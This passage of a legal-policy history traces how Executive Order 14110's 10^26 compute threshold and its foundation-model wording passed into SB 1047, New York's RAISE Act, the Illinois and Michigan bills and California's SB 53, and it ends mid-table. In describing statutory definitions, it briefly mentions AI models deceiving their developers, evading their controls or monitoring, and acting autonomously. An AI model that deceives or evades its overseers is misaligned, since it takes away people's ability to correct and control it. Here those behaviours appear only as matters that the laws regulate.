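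The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a House bill introduced in December 2023, adapted the definition more freely. It dropped "dual-use" from the name and lowered the minimum size from tens of billions of parameters to one billion. Recital 98 of the EU's AI Act also mentions a billion parameters, but a shared round number is poor evidence that either text influenced the other.

The bill kept the test of dangerous performance, although the test fit its purpose poorly. Its sponsors wanted developers to disclose information about their training data, partly to help copyright holders, and a model can raise copyright problems without being useful for making weapons. The lower parameter threshold brought in smaller models, but the performance test could still have excluded many of them.

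A 2024 framework by Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues borrowed less from the executive order's definition. According to a comparison by Gupta and colleagues, the framework includes the 10^26 threshold but does not require self-supervision, large data or a minimum number of parameters.

### The link to the EU's 10^25 threshold

Four weeks after Biden signed the order, the EU's Spanish presidency wrote a draft with a compute threshold of 10^26, which the EU's negotiators then lowered to 10^25.

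The draft makes some American influence likely, because the EU first proposed the order's number rather than 10^25, at a time when the order was the most prominent government text to use it. But *Frontier AI Regulation* had been public since July and may be the source of both numbers. The shared figure does not show which of the two the presidency relied on, and the draft does not name a source.

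The reduction to 10^25 looks like a separate European decision. On the estimates that Gupta and colleagues collected, GPT-4 was above the EU's threshold but below the American one. Negotiators who wanted the Act's strictest duties to apply to a leading model already on the market had good reason to choose the lower number. This is an inference from the threshold's effect, and other considerations might also have mattered.

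The thresholds also have different legal effects. The AI Act's figure creates only a presumption, so a provider above it can still argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The order required only reports above 10^26, but it gave developers no comparable way to contest the requirement. The EU counted only floating-point operations and did not adopt the order's lower threshold for biological models. Both texts let an executive body revise the figure, the Commission in the EU and the Commerce Department in the United States.

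Singh suggests that EU definitions later shaped the technical criteria used by American agencies. The compute threshold does not support this. In September 2024, BIS proposed to keep the threshold at 10^26, although the AI Act had already entered into force with 10^25.

### The revocation and what survived it

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148. Section 3(k) and the instruction to collect reports lost their legal force. Three days later he signed another order directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

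Neither of Commerce's proposed rules had become final when the order was revoked. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the developers' rule as a proposal in November 2024. The revocation removed the presidential instruction that had prompted both proposals, but it did not repeal the Defense Production Act or the emergency powers behind the cloud rule, so a later administration could propose similar rules. The House transparency bill had already lapsed when that Congress ended in early January.

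One federal use of the threshold became a binding rule. In January 2025 BIS imposed export controls on the weights of certain "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", whose developers had not published the weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the controls covered closed-weight models trained on more than 10^26 operations, because BIS considered compute a reasonable proxy for performance. The rule kept the order's "dual-use" label and compute threshold but not its five-part description. The order's revocation did not cancel the rule, because the rule rested on export-control law. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

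The NIST and NTIA documents remained published, though they had never been binding. Lenhart and colleagues describe the dual-use framing as persisting in Commerce proposals and NIST guidance, which is accurate if "persisting" does not imply legal force. State legislators could keep using the order's wording because a state law does not depend on the executive order its drafters copied.

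## The order's wording in state bills and New York's first RAISE Act, 2024 and 2025

California's legislators began using the order's wording while the order was still in force. On 7 February 2024, just over three months after Biden signed the order, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of very large AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. The bill regulated "covered models". Its first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined these to include any model whose training in 2024 took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

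The order used the same number and phrase only to set an interim threshold for reports to the Commerce Department. In SB 1047, the number helped define which models were regulated, so the bill's safety protocols, shutdown controls and penalties depended on it.

### Evidence that SB 1047 borrowed from the order

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the order's reporting requirements and adds that the bill "uses the same threshold". The analysis gives the committee's account, not the drafters', but Wiener's office was working with the committee on amendments at the time.

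The bill's definition of a computing cluster is further evidence. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, refers to machines "transitively connected by data center networking", meaning that two machines count as connected if they are linked through others. SB 1047 has the same unusual phrase, followed by the order's figures for network speed and computing capacity. The first version left out "per second" after "100 gigabits", an error corrected by the April hearing. The drafters also dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre, and used the definition differently. The order required owners to report their clusters to the government, whereas SB 1047 required operators to check the identity and plans of customers buying enough compute to train a covered model.

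Section 3 of the order defines "integer operation" and "floating-point operation". SB 1047 and, later, New York's RAISE Act used the terms without defining them. Engineers know what the terms mean, but the order's definitions also count an "assignment" (storing a value), and the state texts leave open whether this counts.

Wiener's reason for the 10^26 threshold was close to the order's. He told the committee that the largest existing models were believed to have used about 10^25 operations, and that safety tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities yet. He argued that it would be prudent to test models above 10^26. The committee's analysis named GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of the "frontier models" the bill focused on, although by Wiener's figures all three were below the compute threshold.

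SB 1047 followed the order's wording for compute but came to use international wording for AI in general. Its first definition of an "artificial intelligence model" was a shortened form of the federal definition of AI, which dates from a 2020 statute and which the order adopted by reference. An amendment of 20 March replaced that definition with wording close to the OECD's. The Senate committee, working with Wiener and others, then added an element of NIST's definition. The committee argued that California's dozens of AI bills should use one definition in line with international practice.

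### From dangerous capabilities to critical harms

SB 1047 covered the order's three examples of dangerous performance in the same sequence but did not use them to define a covered model.

| Danger | Order, 2023 | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier for non-experts | creation or use of such a weapon, causing mass casualties | unchanged |
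| Cyberattacks | finding and exploiting software flaws automatically | at least $500 million of damage through attacks on critical infrastructure | mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage through such attacks |
| Loss of control | evading human control through deception | at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human | mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage by a model doing so with limited human oversight |

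The resemblance is weaker evidence of copying than the cluster definition is. "Chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear" is a standard phrase in security policy, and these three dangers were common in writing about advanced AI by 2024. California's drafters also changed the third danger considerably. A model that deceives its operators but causes no damage would fit the order's example but not California's.

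In the first version of SB 1047, the list defined a "hazardous capability". A developer that could reasonably rule out such a capability could avoid most of the bill's other duties by making a "positive safety determination" and certifying it under penalty of perjury. This partly kept the order's approach, with compute as only a first screen.

The exemption, which the drafters had renamed the "limited duty exemption", was removed in June 2024, according to the list of amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). After that, the developer of a model above the thresholds had the full set of duties even if it could show that the model was harmless. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*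 (2024), no longer mentions hazardous capabilities, and its list instead defines "critical harm", the outcome that developers had to take reasonable care to prevent.

The final text of SB 1047 also differed from the order in requiring developers to take safeguards into account "as appropriate" when they tested for unreasonable risk. The order's definition disregarded safeguards. The difference makes sense because the definition was meant to identify dangerous models, while the bill's requirement was meant to help judge whether a developer had been careful enough.

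### The training-cost test

As algorithms improve, models trained with less compute can match those above a fixed threshold, so the first version of SB 1047 also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on standard benchmarks to one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell what this meant in practice. It added that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that small malicious models could be more dangerous than large ones.

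By June, amendments to SB 1047 had removed the performance test and added a cost test. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a web page explaining an early version, had described covered models as ones that "would cost over $100,000,000 to train", which was a prediction about models above the compute threshold. The amended bill made that cost a requirement, so a covered model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, based on the average market price of cloud compute when training began.

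The new condition made coverage depend on the rental price of chips. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible figure for a leading AI chip in 2024. The smallest model at the threshold would need:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour that costs about $139 million, and the bill would have covered any slightly larger model, but at $1.40 an hour the cost falls to about $97 million and the bill would not have covered the same model. SB 1047 would also have raised the $100 million threshold each year with consumer prices, so the cost test would have become harder to meet even if chip prices had stayed the same.

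The Assembly committee restored some of the order's flexibility. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold, and if it did nothing, 10^26 would continue to apply. The committee said the threshold might need to fall if a model trained with 10^25 operations became capable of causing critical harm, or rise if models at 10^26 turned out to be harmless and gave the regulator too much paperwork.

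But the agency could not change the cost test, which the committee described as "baked into the definition". At $2 an hour, training a model with 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have brought in almost none of the models that worried the committee, because they would still have failed the cost test. In practice, the agency could have narrowed the law much more easily than widened it.

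### The fine-tuning rule

Unlike the order, SB 1047 set a compute threshold for modified models, because it had to settle who was responsible for them. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. If it used less compute, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer still had duties concerning it.

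The Assembly committee thought this threshold was far too high. It cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which is 65 million times the roughly 200,000 tokens in the 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples that OpenAI said were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. A customer could therefore change a model's behaviour substantially while the original developer remained responsible, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of changes. The committee kept the threshold but gave the agency power to revise it.

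Later amendments added a requirement to the fine-tuning rule that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and put the same condition into the definition of a fine-tuned derivative. Read literally, the amended text seems to have left a gap, because a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative unless it was also combined with other software. A court might have closed the gap by treating the copy as still the original covered model, since more than 10^26 operations had gone into training it.

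California's SB 1047 never became law, so no court had to interpret its wording. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendments before the bill passed in late August, and CalMatters' *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records the governor's veto on 29 September. Drafters in other states could still use the text.

### New York's RAISE Act as first signed

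New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. A 2026 chapter amendment repealed and replaced the article she had signed. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), combines definitions from the order with definitions from SB 1047.

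The RAISE Act's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" comes from the order. Under section 3(c) of the order, a model is the part of an information system that applies "AI technology", turning inputs into outputs with "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". New York's version spells out "AI" and covers "an information system or component of an information system", but is otherwise identical. SB 1047 has no such definition, so New York's drafters must have taken it from the order or from another text that had copied the order.

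New York's definition of "artificial intelligence" also matches the order's, but that is weak evidence that the drafters copied the order, because the wording comes from the 2020 federal statute and they could have copied it from there.

The four added words, "an information system or", blur the distinction between a model and the system around it. Under the order, only a component of a system could be a model, whereas the RAISE Act's definition could also cover a whole product. A developer might therefore have to decide whether to add up the training compute of several models inside one product. For example, two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each are below the threshold separately but above it together. The act did not address this, though a court would probably have been reluctant to count them as one model.

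The act defined a "frontier model" in two ways. The first was a model trained using more than 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" with a compute cost above $100 million. The threshold of 10^26 and the phrase in brackets come originally from the order. The cost test comes from SB 1047, as does the method of calculating the cost, which uses average market prices for cloud compute at the start of training "as reasonably assessed by" the developer.

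Between March and June, New York's legislators narrowed which compute counted toward a model's cost. The New York State Senate's first print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted all compute "used in training a model". The final text counted only compute used in "the final training run", which it did not define. A company might spend $90 million on initial training and $30 million on later reinforcement learning. Its model would be a frontier model if both stages formed one run, at a cost of $120 million, but not if only the last stage counted, at $30 million.

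### Distilled models

The act also defined as a frontier model any model made by knowledge distillation from a model of the first kind, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Neither the order nor SB 1047 had a separate rule for distillation. New York's drafters added one and left out California's fine-tuning rule. A distilled model did not have to reach any compute threshold. At the prices assumed above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the threshold for other models.

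The technique had to use a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The rule therefore did not cover a company that trained a model of equal size on a rival's output.

The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company with a frontier model of the first kind always met the spending test, because such a model already cost more than $100 million. The test therefore mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled. A company that spent $20 million distilling a competitor's frontier model had made a frontier model, but it would not have become a large developer, with duties under the act, until it had made six such models.

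In the March version, every distilled model was a frontier model whatever it cost, and the $5 million test was part of the definition of a large developer. Moving the test into the definition of a frontier model meant that a student's cheap distilled model no longer counted as one. The student would not have had a large developer's duties under either version.

### What New York took from SB 1047

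The act's list of safety incidents is nearly identical to California's. Both begin with a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", then list the theft or escape of model weights, the failure of controls and unauthorised use. The definition of "critical harm" also reuses California's language about crimes, including the phrase "the solicitation or aiding and abetting of such a crime". New York raised the damage figure to $1 billion, replaced "mass casualties" with the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, and dropped cyberattacks as a separate category. The shared passages leave little doubt that SB 1047, or a later draft based on it, was a source.

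New York did not copy California's arrangements for updating the thresholds. The act did not let an agency change the 10^26 figure or the cost tests, and it did not adjust the cost tests for inflation, so only the legislature could change them.

| | Order, 2023 | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | RAISE Act as first signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of 10^26 | interim trigger for reports | one of two ways to be a covered model | required, except for fine-tuned models | required, except for distilled models |
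| Cost test | none | none | over $100 million | over $100 million |
| Models made from other models | covered if easily made dangerous | all derivatives | fine-tuning: at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | distillation: over $5 million |
| Change without new legislation | by the Commerce Department | through the performance test | by a state agency from 2027, compute only | none |

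A figure that Biden's order had used provisionally was now fixed in New York's statute.

### Illinois and a shared template

A 2025 Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (HB 3506), has no compute threshold, but its definition of a "foundation model" is a shortened version of a different part of the order, section 3(k).

| Order, section 3(k) | Illinois HB 3506 |
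|---|---|
| "is trained on broad data" | "is trained on a broad data set" |
| "generally uses self-supervision" | "uses self-supervision in the training process" |
| "contains at least tens of billions of parameters" | none |
| "is applicable across a wide range of contexts" | "is applicable across a wide range of contexts" |
| high performance at dangerous tasks | none; the bill defines "critical risk" separately |

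The last phrase about contexts and the sequence of the elements make it very likely that the definition came from the order. The drafters may have taken it from a later text, because the Commerce Department's proposals and the House transparency bill of December 2023 had already reused it. They deleted "generally", which made self-supervision a requirement rather than a typical feature. A model trained entirely on labelled examples would therefore fall outside the Illinois definition, however capable it was.

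Without the parameter count and the performance test, the definition covers many models. The bill limits its reach by defining a "developer" as someone who has trained a foundation model using at least $100 million of compute.

HB 3506 also clearly borrowed from SB 1047. Its definition of "employee" refers to advisers who deal with risks from "covered models and covered model derivatives". Those are California's terms, and the Illinois bill does not define them or use them anywhere else. Its findings also repeat California's sentence about AI's potential to "catalyze innovation", but name the beneficiaries as "Illinoisans and the Illinois economy" instead of Californians and their economy.

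Other passages suggest that a draft circulated among several states. The March version of New York's bill refers once to creating "another foundation model" in a way that would produce "critical risk", but defines neither term. Illinois's bill defines both and has a similar passage about testing. New York's legislators replaced the two terms before the final vote.

A Michigan bill of June 2025, HB 4668, is even closer to the Illinois bill. The Michigan Legislature's *Artificial intelligence safety and security transparency act* (2025) lists almost the same contents for a safety protocol. Both bills require a report every 90 days covering the period from 120 to 30 days beforehand, a detail that two drafters are unlikely to have invented separately. Michigan's bill also requires considering whether a model could be "executed with increased computational resources", as New York's final text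 does but the Illinois bill does not. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) described the New York and Michigan measures as similar legislation.

These overlaps make a common template likely, though many of them could have arisen as each state copied from the one before. It is less clear who wrote such a template. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, the three advocacy groups that sponsored SB 1047, are natural candidates because sponsors often supply bill text, but the bills do not list an outside drafter.

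If there was a template, legislators could change its definition of a foundation model and keep the rest. Illinois's bill uses the order's phrases about self-supervision and contexts, while Michigan's uses the European Parliament's "designed for generality of output" and "distinctive tasks". A general-purpose model trained without self-supervision could therefore be a foundation model under Michigan's bill but not Illinois's, although the two bills would have imposed nearly the same duties.

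## California's SB 53 and the three earlier texts it combines, 2025

Two weeks after Michigan's bill was introduced, the same European phrases were in SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the definitions in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. Most of these definitions have a recognisable source.

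| Term in SB 53 | Wording or content | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence model | "an engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input how to generate outputs | the OECD's definition of an AI system |
| Foundation model | "Trained on a broad data set"; "Designed for generality of output"; "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | the European Parliament's text of June 2023 |
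| Frontier model | a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | Executive Order 14110, by way of SB 1047 |
| Catastrophic risk | mass casualties or huge losses from weapons, cyberattacks, certain crimes or a model evading control | the order's three examples and SB 1047's list of harms |
| Large frontier developer | annual gross revenues above $500 million, counting affiliates | none of the three |

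Since a frontier model must be a foundation model under SB 53, the European wording can decide whether the law applies. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a model that only forecasts the weather. It could argue that it never designed the model for general output, and if a court agreed, SB 53 would not cover the model. New York's first RAISE Act had no such requirement, so the same model would have been a frontier model if its compute cost more than $100 million.

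### How the definition of a foundation model changed

AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a copy collected on 5 March, shows an early, much smaller version of SB 53 that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster. It defined a foundation model with phrases from Biden's order rather than the European wording added later, and it left out "generally", the parameter count and the test of dangerous performance.

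Illinois's HB 3506, as first printed, had made the same cuts and kept the same leftover terms from SB 1047, "covered models and covered model derivatives". Two drafters working separately are unlikely to have done both, so either one bill copied the other or both came from a shared draft.

Illinois was the first of the two to change its definition publicly. On 18 March, Representative Daniel Didech filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), which replaced the whole bill. The amendment kept the phrase "broad data set" and took the other two parts of the definition from the European Parliament's text.

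| Text | Data | Training or design | Range of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, June 2023 | "trained on broad data at scale" | "designed for generality of output" | "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| SB 53, early March 2025 | "Trained on broad data" | "Uses self-supervision in the training process" | "Applicable across a wide range of contexts" |
| Illinois, as introduced | "is trained on a broad data set" | "uses self-supervision in the training process" | "is applicable across a wide range of contexts" |
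| Illinois amendment, 18 March 2025 | "is trained on a broad data set" | "is designed for generality of output" | "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| Michigan, 24 June 2025 | "Is trained on a broad data set" | "Is designed for generality of output" | "Is adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 and as enacted | "Trained on a broad data set" | "Designed for generality of output" | "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" |

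The Illinois amendment is the best candidate for the text through which the Parliament's wording reached California. The final SB 53 and the Illinois amendment both have "broad data set", while the Parliament's text and the early SB 53 have "broad data". Illinois also kept the Parliament's "can be adapted", which California shortened to "adaptable".

The two bills also share a disclosure requirement. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, summarises the bill as it stood on 8 July. By then SB 53 required large developers to publish safety protocols and to explain "how, if at all," they excluded certain foundation models from those protocols. The Illinois amendment had the same requirement in nearly the same words. This makes a link between the two bills very likely, but an unpublished draft used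 in both states would explain the similarities equally well.

The date of California's switch is less clear. LegiScan lists amendments on 27 March, 23 May and 8 July, between the March copy and the July hearing. Michigan's bill suggests that the switch came in one of the first two. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) uses California's word "adaptable", and it defines an employee as someone who performs services "for wages or salary under a contract of employment", which matches the early SB 53 and not the Illinois bill. If Michigan's drafters were working from SB 53, it probably contained the European wording by June. But they too might have worked from a shared draft.

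The switch also removed the requirement of self-supervision, which may have been the reason for it.

### The evidence for a European source

A second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, was written for a hearing on 11 September and says that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". This is the nearest thing to a drafter's statement, but it is weak evidence for the source of the foundation-model definition. Committee staff wrote it, not Wiener's office, and it comes in a discussion of which companies the bill should cover. It also refers to the AI Act, whose final definition is quite different from California's. The claim that SB 53's definition derives from the Parliament's text is therefore an inference from the wording.

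The inference is strong, though the word "distinctive" alone would not support it, because it also appears in the Spanish presidency's draft and in recital 98 of the final AI Act. But neither the draft nor the Act's definition includes "designed for generality of output", and both test what a model can do competently instead of what people can adapt it to do. Of these European texts, only the Parliament's shares all these features with California's definition. Whoever introduced the wording into the state bills must have had that text or something that quoted it, such as one of the law-firm briefings from 2023.

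Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives a different account in the SB 53 entry published by Lenhart and colleagues. Bogen traces the definition to the Stanford paper and says California adapted it by "removing technical implementation details". Bogen sees likely European influence only in the phrase about generality.

The two accounts can both be right about where the definition originated, since the Parliament had adapted Stanford's. But Bogen's version implies that California's drafters edited Stanford's sentence, whereas the March copy shows that they started from the order's. The word "distinctive" also cannot have come from the Stanford paper, which has "downstream tasks" instead.

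"Distinctive" probably does not change the definition's meaning, because any task that differs from others has some feature that sets it apart, so in practice the two words describe nearly the same tasks. A company could argue from the word's literal meaning that summarising and translating text are too ordinary to count, but the committee's September analysis does not suggest that the tasks have to be unusual. It describes foundation models as tools trained on data "covering a wide range of knowledge and skills" that developers can fine-tune for specific tasks. For a very large but specialised model, such as the weather model above, the dispute would more likely be about whether its data was broad or its design general.

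Dropping "at scale" from the definition of a foundation model matters little for frontier models, because nobody reaches 10^26 operations without a great deal of data or a very large model. It could matter where SB 53 uses "foundation model" on its own. For example, the law excludes from catastrophic risk any information that the public can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a wider definition narrows this exclusion. If a small open model counts as a foundation model, a developer whose own model gives dangerous advice about pathogens cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that the small model gives the same advice.

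### The OECD's definition and the order's number

SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" by reusing SB 1047's mixture of OECD and NIST wording. The definition keeps the OECD's points about inference and autonomy but leaves out adaptiveness and the OECD's examples of outputs, such as predictions and recommendations.

SB 53 uses this wording to define a model, whereas SB 1047 had used it to define "artificial intelligence" in general, so SB 53 describes a model as a kind of system. This definition was already in the March copy and did not change afterwards.

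The compute threshold was added later. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill in April still defined a "developer" as anyone who had trained a foundation model with at least $100 million of compute. By 8 July the test was "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", so the amendments of either 23 May or 8 July must have introduced that number.

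The wording first appeared in the order, but SB 53 more likely took it directly from SB 1047, because Wiener wrote both bills. By then the order had been revoked for at least four months.

In July the threshold was part of the definition of a "large developer". A company that crossed it with one model would have needed a safety protocol for its foundation models, except any it excluded as posing no material catastrophic risk. The amendments before the September hearing moved the threshold into the definition of a new term, "frontier model". If a company had trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another with 10^24, the July version could have applied to both, but the enacted law applies only to the larger one.

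### Counting later training

SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold as well as the original training run. For example, a company might use 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning:

7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 operations

Neither stage reaches the threshold, but together they make the model a frontier model.

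Bogen describes this as a departure from similar definitions, which had "typically tied compute thresholds only to model training". That is true of Biden's order and SB 1047's main threshold, but the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines had already covered fine-tuning. California's contribution was an explicit statutory rule for adding up the stages.

Bogen also finds it unclear whether the compute that models use to reason through problems after release would count toward the threshold. Judging by the text, it probably would not, because answering a user's question neither trains nor modifies the model.

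The rule is harder to apply when one company modifies another's model. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with another 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the result seems to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use," enough compute to meet the threshold. Neither company has done that alone, so on this reading the model has no frontier developer and nobody has duties for it.

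In a letter quoted in the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for the bill to state that a frontier developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted definitions include no such statement. SB 1047 had tried to divide responsibility with a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which SB 53 dropped.

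### From the order's three dangers to "catastrophic risk"

SB 53 follows SB 1047 in using the list of dangers to define what developers must guard against, not which models the law covers. The list changed several times during 2025.

| | Order, 2023 | SB 53, early March 2025 | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier for non-experts | creation and release of such a weapon | "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one | unchanged |
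| Cyberattacks | finding and exploiting software flaws automatically | any cyberattack | conducting or assisting in a cyberattack | a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight" |
| Other crimes | none | crimes by a model that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony | murder, assault, extortion or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight" |
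| Loss of control | evading human control through deception | evading the control of the developer or user | unchanged | unchanged |
| Harm required | none specified | more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | unchanged | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |

The row on other crimes comes from SB 1047. SB 53 kept the crimes but restored evasion of control as a separate item, which made its list closer to the order's than SB 1047's was. SB 53 may have borrowed from the order here, but the evidence is much weaker than for the compute threshold. All three dangers were standard topics in AI safety by 2025, and the wording is mostly different. For example, the order referred to help for "non-experts" while SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance", though both phrases express the same worry.

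SB 53 moved the order's reference to deception into its definition of a "critical safety incident". The term includes a model using "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit this behavior.

The largest change in substance was to cyberattacks. The enacted definition covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes cases where criminals use a frontier model to write malicious software but direct the attack themselves. The July version's "assist in a cyberattack" would probably cover a model capable of this, as would the order's example if the model could find and exploit software flaws automatically. Yet the law's findings still list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers, a phrase that would easily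 include the criminals' attack.

### The California report and the revenue test

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025.

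The report did not recommend a particular compute threshold. In the passages quoted in the Assembly committee's September analysis, it agreed with earlier researchers that no single metric was adequate. It cited the EU's AI Act, which lets the regulator consider evidence besides compute, such as a model's capabilities and number of users. It also argued that lawmakers should be able to replace the metrics themselves as well as update the numbers.

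SB 53 followed some of this advice. The report had compared thresholds by "determination time, measurability, and external verifiability", meaning how early a company can tell whether it is covered, how easy the threshold is to measure and whether outsiders can check the result. Three weeks later, the July version of the bill would have required the state's attorney general to consider very similar questions when updating the definition of a large developer. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology reviews the definition instead and can only recommend changes to the legislature.

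California kept the order's threshold of 10^26 instead of adopting the EU's 10^25. It also did not let an agency designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, as the Commission can under the AI Act.

The revenue test goes against the report's advice. The report called generic thresholds based on a developer's characteristics "generally undesirable". It said they can miss small companies with influential and potentially risky models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and can include large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The Assembly committee added a test of $100 million in annual revenue in July to avoid overburdening start-ups. The figure had risen to $500 million by September.

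The report's second objection has little force against SB 53, because the revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. The first is harder to answer, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies used it to argue that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

The September amendments partly met this objection by creating two tiers. A frontier developer with less revenue must still report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but it does not have to write a safety framework or publish summaries of its risk assessments. According to Bogen, Wiener wanted the requirements to apply to only "a small number of well-resourced companies", and a financial test suits that purpose.

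Revenue is an imperfect measure of resources, however. A start-up that raised $2 billion from investors, spent half of it on training and had no sales would remain in the lighter tier unless its affiliates had enough revenue. New York's first RAISE Act would have treated the same start-up as a large developer, because that version counted a company's spending on training its frontier models.

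## New York, Illinois and Congress take up California's wording, 2026

Governor Hochul signed New York's first RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the chapter amendment that replaced it on 27 March 2026. The first act was due to take effect 90 days after signing, so it was probably formally in force for about a week before the amendment postponed the law to 1 January 2027.

The amendment is S8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Its definitions come almost entirely from California's SB 53.

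### New York's new definitions

The new definition of a foundation model copies all three parts of California's word for word, including the phrase "distinctive tasks". Two states had now enacted the European Parliament's unusual adjective "distinctive".

New York's definition of a frontier model also matches California's, including the rule that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the 10^26 operations. New York even kept California's roundabout definition of a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as would meet the "technical specifications" in another subdivision, and changed only the number of that subdivision.

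New York replaced its first definition of an AI model, which came from Biden's order, with California's "engineered or machine-based system". The new definition is no better at distinguishing a model from the product around it.

There is unusually good evidence that New York copied California's wording. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that California's text had replaced much of the act, and that the amended law "conforms to" California's in which models it covers. The wording alone would be convincing, because New York's findings mention AI's promise for "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a benefit that California's legislature had promised to Californians.

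### What New York dropped and what it kept

To adopt California's definitions, New York dropped its $100 million cost test for frontier models and its separate category for distilled models. It also began identifying large developers by California's test of $500 million in annual revenue instead of by what they had spent on training. The effect varies among the cases below. Their costs assume the chip prices used earlier for SB 1047, except in the first case, where the chips are cheaper.

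| Case | First RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $95 million | not a frontier model | frontier model |
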